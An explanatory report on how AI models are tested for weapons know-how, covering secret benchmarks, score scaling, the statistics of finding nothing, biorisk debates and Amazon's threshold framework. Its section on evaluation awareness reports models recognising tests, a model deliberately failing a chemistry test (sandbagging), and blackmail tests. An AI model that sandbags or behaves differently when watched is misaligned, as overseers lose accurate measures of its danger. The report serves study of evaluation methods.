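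Replacing a test takes time from specialists who are also needed for red-teaming. A new test also has no earlier results, so at first nobody can say whether 40% on it is better or worse than last year's 60% on the old one.

### NIST's tests on unpublished data

The usual remedy for leakage is to keep the questions private, as UK AISI does with its biology and chemistry tests and Scale AI does with DualChem. In July 2026, NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a general platform for this kind of testing. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, not CAISI. According to the programme's overview (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them. NIST will publish a ranking that names each model and gives its score with the uncertainty.

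The platform is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases. The first tasks NIST (2026) announced involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none is about weapons. NIST's *FAQs* advise readers not to expect a model to do equally well on other tasks.

Such a platform could probably host some chemistry and biology tests of weapons know-how. NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive but not secret, and it wants to accept data that the owners do not want to make public. Tests that contain Restricted Data would have to stay with the NNSA. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can keep its model out, unless the model is open-weight and somebody else submits it.

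Testing a closed model on its developer's computers exposes private test questions to the developer. When Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its private question set on the model.

Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence, since they had only four private benchmarks to study, but it is what one would expect, because a model that has learned virology will do well on virology questions it has never seen.

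### Who can check a secret test?

Keeping a test secret makes its questions less likely to leak, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are relevant or the answer key is correct. Mistakes in tests are common enough for this to matter. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks that models often failed had marking that rejected correct solutions. It discovered this because it could inspect the tasks. If a secret biology test had the same fault, a government might underestimate what models can do.

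Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants CAISI to publish a set of tests alongside the classified ones so that others can check the work. Taylor helped set up the centre and now heads an AI company. Taylor answers the objection that publishing tests would show adversaries what to evade, arguing that people trust the encryption methods protecting federal systems because they are public.

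The comparison with encryption holds only in part. A good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, but a test stops measuring ability once models have learned its questions. Taylor's argument is much stronger for the methods and marking rules, which don't reveal the questions.

Some testers already keep part of their material hidden. The ARC tests have public questions for practice and hidden ones for official scores. SecureBio licenses some of its tests to developers but reserves ABLE for independent assessment. Outsiders still have to trust whoever holds the hidden material, but at least the holder is not the company whose model is being tested.

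### Comparing scores when the questions change

Even scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable. The full Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many of them with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that need images, so its score covers 107. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers 101 text questions.

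Changing the software that runs a test can also change the scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and they show that a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

CAISI puts different tests on one scale with item response theory, a method from human exams such as the GRE. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, from the record of which models succeeded at which tasks. The formula is:

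p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the probability that the model succeeds. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its scale of overall ability.

CAISI then sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a task (odds of 1 to 1). A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. If the first model's chance had been 90% (9 to 1), the better model's would be about 99% (90 to 1). The same improvement adds 41 percentage points in the first case and only 9 in the second, so large differences in ability can produce only small differences in score near the top of an easy test.

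The method requires that at least one model take both the old and new tests, or that the tests share some tasks. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a hard task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at an old task with a difficulty of 1,000 points, so its ability is also 1,000. If it succeeds at a new task only 9% of the time (odds of 1 to 10), the new task has a difficulty of 1,400. A newer model that succeeds at the new task half the time then has an ability of 1,400, even if it never took the old test.

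The overlap between old and new tests must also help distinguish between models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a question every model passes, or every model fails, can't do this. A saturated test is therefore a poor link to its successor, and testers do better to introduce the new test while the old one still distinguishes between models. Leaked questions are worse, because they make newer models look more able than they are, and the error carries into every later comparison. CAISI keeps several older benchmarks in its calculation, which provides the links but also makes its scale depend on public questions.

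CAISI's formula also gives each model a single ability score, even though a model can be better at some tasks than others. Rivera and colleagues found that eight safety benchmarks measured three broad traits, some of which tended to fall as others rose, so one average score could mislead. CAISI partly avoids this by fitting a separate scale for hacking. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on the overall scale, but to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the hacking scale.

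The GLM-5.2 report gives trends only for these two scales, not for weapons know-how. The overall scale includes some chemistry and biology questions, but it mixes them with mathematics and software, so a model could improve a great deal in chemistry while its overall score barely changed.

Researchers outside government have begun to fill the gap for biology. In June 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard with a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its biology tests into one score. Two months later, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, applied item response theory to tests of biology that could serve good or harmful ends. Many of the tasks no longer provided useful information, but a harder group still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers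 think are relevant to real-world risks. An average across mostly easy questions would hide such gains.

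## What can a result establish, and what can it not?

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model correctly explains why an experiment failed, and could not have looked up the answer, it can explain at least some failed experiments. If its explanation is wrong, a better prompt or more time might have produced the right one. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

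Tests are also good for comparing models. When two models get the same questions, tools and time, many flaws in the test affect both scores, so the ranking is more reliable than either score alone. Testing two versions of one model the same way can reveal a change its developer did not announce. But a model's average score can improve even as it gets worse at particular tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of the tasks in one set of British tests.

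### Why is a low score weaker evidence than a high one?

A high score can also be wrong, because the questions leaked, the marking was too lenient, or the model cheated. But a tester who doubts a high score can check the answers for these faults. A low score is harder to check, because a missing answer looks the same whether the model could not produce it or the tester failed to draw it out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with a certain ability passes a test 70% of the time, because testers do not always bring the ability out, while a model without it passes 2% of the time. If the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a pass raises that to 97%, but a fail lowers it only to 23%.

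One reason tests miss abilities is that testers usually limit a model's budget, meaning how many steps it can take, how much text it can produce or how much money it can spend. According to UK AISI, these limits used to make little difference because models soon got stuck. Since November 2025, however, the newest models have made good use of 10 to 50 times more text on hacking tasks. UK AISI has since tested larger budgets in software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, and again found that tests with a fixed budget can understate what a model can do.

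None of those were weapons tests, but the same problem could affect any long task in chemistry or biology. A person who badly wants an answer may spend more than the testers did. A low score is therefore more informative if the testers report how much they spent and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Zhang reports that after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next level of ability might soon be difficult or impossible.

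### What does it mean to find nothing?

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. The true rate of dangerous answers could be zero, but it could also be 1%, since a model with that rate would give no dangerous answers in 100 attempts about 37% of the time.

Statisticians ask how high the true rate of dangerous answers could be before it would be surprising to see none. If the rate is p, the chance of no dangerous answers in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 2.95%. Testers who see none in 100 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

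| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Whether a 3% rate of dangerous answers is reassuring depends on how many times someone can ask. At that rate, a person has about a 14% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in five attempts and about a 95% chance in 100. Zhang asks which number of attempts is closer to what a real attacker would have the time and money to make.

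The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often are not. Suppose testers write ten questions and word each in ten ways. If the model treats all the wordings of a question alike, the testers have only ten independent attempts. The upper limit is then 26%, even though their report can truthfully mention 100 failed attempts. Anthropic had a similar problem with a set of tests for misbehaviour such as blackmail, which it says consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

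Grading errors also weaken the result. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit for 100 attempts doubles to about 6%.

The 3% limit applies only to the kinds of questions the testers asked. Other people ask different questions, and a larger test would not fix that mismatch. Most users are not looking for a weapon, so the rate of dangerous answers across all conversations may be far below 3%. An attacker who knows a subject better than the testers, or who spends months when the testers spent days, may get dangerous answers far more often. The limit also does not apply to versions of the model that nobody tested.

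### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This could distort a result if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from UK AISI, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models judged which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the company's older ones.

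Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble the conversations companies see.

Models sometimes mention unprompted that they might be in a test, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for deceptive behaviour. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports rates of 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, and 1 to 3% for earlier models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference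 Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, a simple calculation on that activity could tell test questions from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

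It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, but in another, the same kind of change had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and acting on it, although it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

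OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Researchers call this sandbagging, and this case is the most relevant to weapons know-how. If a model sandbagged a weapons test, its score would understate the danger.

Some testers are already cautious about their results when a model may have recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's behaviour because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. UK AISI found that two Claude models made no unprompted attempt to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the test.

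If a model recognises that it is being tested for weapons know-how, the effect on the result depends on the kind of test. In a capability test, the model may hold back and get a low score, which is one more reason to distrust low scores. A high score is still good evidence, because a model cannot fake knowledge it doesn't have unless the test lets it cheat. In a safeguard test, the model may refuse more often than it would with a real user, which would make the product look safer than it is. Separate filters are less of a worry, since they check messages whether or not the model has recognised the test.

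None of these studies measured a government's weapons tests, so nobody outside government can say how much the problem affects those tests. Li and colleagues recommend that testers report, alongside each score, how easily models recognise the test. This would not correct a distorted score, but it would show readers which results to treat with the most caution.

### Does a high score mean real danger?

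Even an accurate score measures only what a model knows or can explain. Experts disagree about how much that knowledge helps someone make a weapon, and their debate has mostly been about biological weapons.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that an attacker needs more than information. To cause harm, someone must also make a biological agent and release it, which takes materials, equipment, practical skill and often other people's help. The paper concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. A US government commission on biotechnology had reached a similar conclusion in January 2024.

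This side can also point to experiments. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the research institute RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Experts found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. The AI models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. The later laboratory trial with novices also found no clear benefit from AI, although it could have missed one.

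In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that people overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, and that safety assessments relying on this barrier create a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, they argue that practical skill breaks down into separate abilities, and that much of each can be put into words, so a language model could teach them. They don't claim that practical skill is unnecessary.

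Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training, but he learned difficult chemistry from online sources, obtained what he needed and solved problems as they arose. Brent and McKelvey contend that this work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They add that existing benchmarks overlook how AI could help skilled people as well as beginners.

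The Breivik case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, but not how often, because it leaves out everyone who tried something similar and gave up. Making explosives also does not require keeping living cells free of contamination, as making biological weapons can. Breivik did this without AI. If the internet and persistence were enough, practical skill may be a weaker barrier than many experts assume, but AI may also add less to the danger.

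The conversations with the models show that the models could give good instructions, but not that a novice could follow them. In the laboratory trial, few participants finished the core tasks, even with stronger models. Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that the volunteers were less driven than Breivik and that some of them did finish.

Materials and equipment are a separate barrier, but *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test, gives three reasons why knowledge might still matter. Laboratory automation and outsourcing could make equipment easier to get, some kinds of knowledge help people obtain what they lack, and knowledge of a more dangerous agent could make a successful attack worse. The first reason is a forecast, so it supports continued testing more than it supports assuming that today's high scores mean danger.

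Concern has grown since 2024. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that AI tools can partly replace practical knowledge that once took decades to acquire. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI had concluded by April 2025 that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. The next month, Anthropic published trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53. These findings make the reassuring conclusions of 2024 about what models can explain out of date, but they are weaker evidence about whether people can carry out the work.

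Much of the evidence that might settle the dispute is secret, including, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious groups and the technical problems that hold them back. Government testers with access to that evidence may be able to judge what a score means for a particular group. For everyone else, a high score is a good reason to strengthen safeguards and run further tests, but it does not show how likely an attack is.

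### Who decides how much help is too much?

Testers can measure how much a model helps, but deciding how much help is acceptable is partly a value judgement. A stricter limit would lower the risk to the public, but it would also make products less useful and deny answers to many chemists and biologists in order to stop a few people.

So far, AI companies have mostly made this decision themselves. Their safety policies typically set an ability threshold and describe the protections the company will add if a model reaches it. Zhang finds that governments have mainly required companies to disclose how they manage such risks, without telling them which technical measures to take. Companies also may not keep to their thresholds under commercial pressure.

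Companies set their thresholds with different attackers in mind. In the policies that Zhang compared in April 2026, Amazon's threshold for these weapons covered non-experts, Google DeepMind's covered people with low to medium resources, and Microsoft's also covered people with doctorates. Nvidia's policy did not describe an attacker. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, even if both companies agreed on every test result.

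### The threshold exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, propose a way to make such decisions more consistent. Before a trial begins, its organisers would have to state who counts as a non-expert, what kind of attack the participants will plan, and which results would count as too much help. This would make it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results.

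A trial of the framework on an unreleased model had 527 participants. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned an attack with the model and some with only a search engine. Others planned without the model on one day and revised their plan with it on another. The trial could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people start a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

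Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model counted as giving material uplift only if at least one rating improved by 10% or more of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. A model exceeds the framework's overall threshold only if it gives material uplift and expert-level instruction, its instructions are specific enough to act on, and the plans seem likely enough to succeed, judged against the record of real attempts.

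| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Lowest average estimate that the attacker would deliver the weapon | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Lowest average estimate of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | Not assessed |

The model met all the criteria only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second round of tests it no longer exceeded the threshold. The nuclear scenario was about obtaining and smuggling nuclear material, so the result does not show whether the model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. A national laboratory's secrets matter most for testing that ability.

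Some of the numerical limits are matters of judgement. Gupta and colleagues chose 10% of cases as the cut-off for expert-level instruction after discussions with experts. The rule that a rating must improve by 10% of its scale treats small and large probabilities differently. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9%, the ninefold increase would not count, but a rise from 50% to 60% would. The lowest average estimate for biological plans was 2.6%, so on that rating even a rise from zero to that level would not have counted.

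Requiring an improvement in both new and revised plans reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The three "no" results in the table are therefore weaker evidence than the one "yes".

The framework is also designed around a particular kind of attacker. The trial excluded people with no relevant education and people with a lot of it, so it cannot show how much the model would help a trained scientist. Governments worried about well-funded groups would need to repeat the trial with different participants.

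Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of success are experts' estimates. An expert who considers hands-on skill a serious barrier will probably rate a plan as less likely to succeed than an expert who agrees with Brent and McKelvey would. The choice of experts can therefore affect whether a model crosses the threshold, even if everyone agrees that its instructions are correct.
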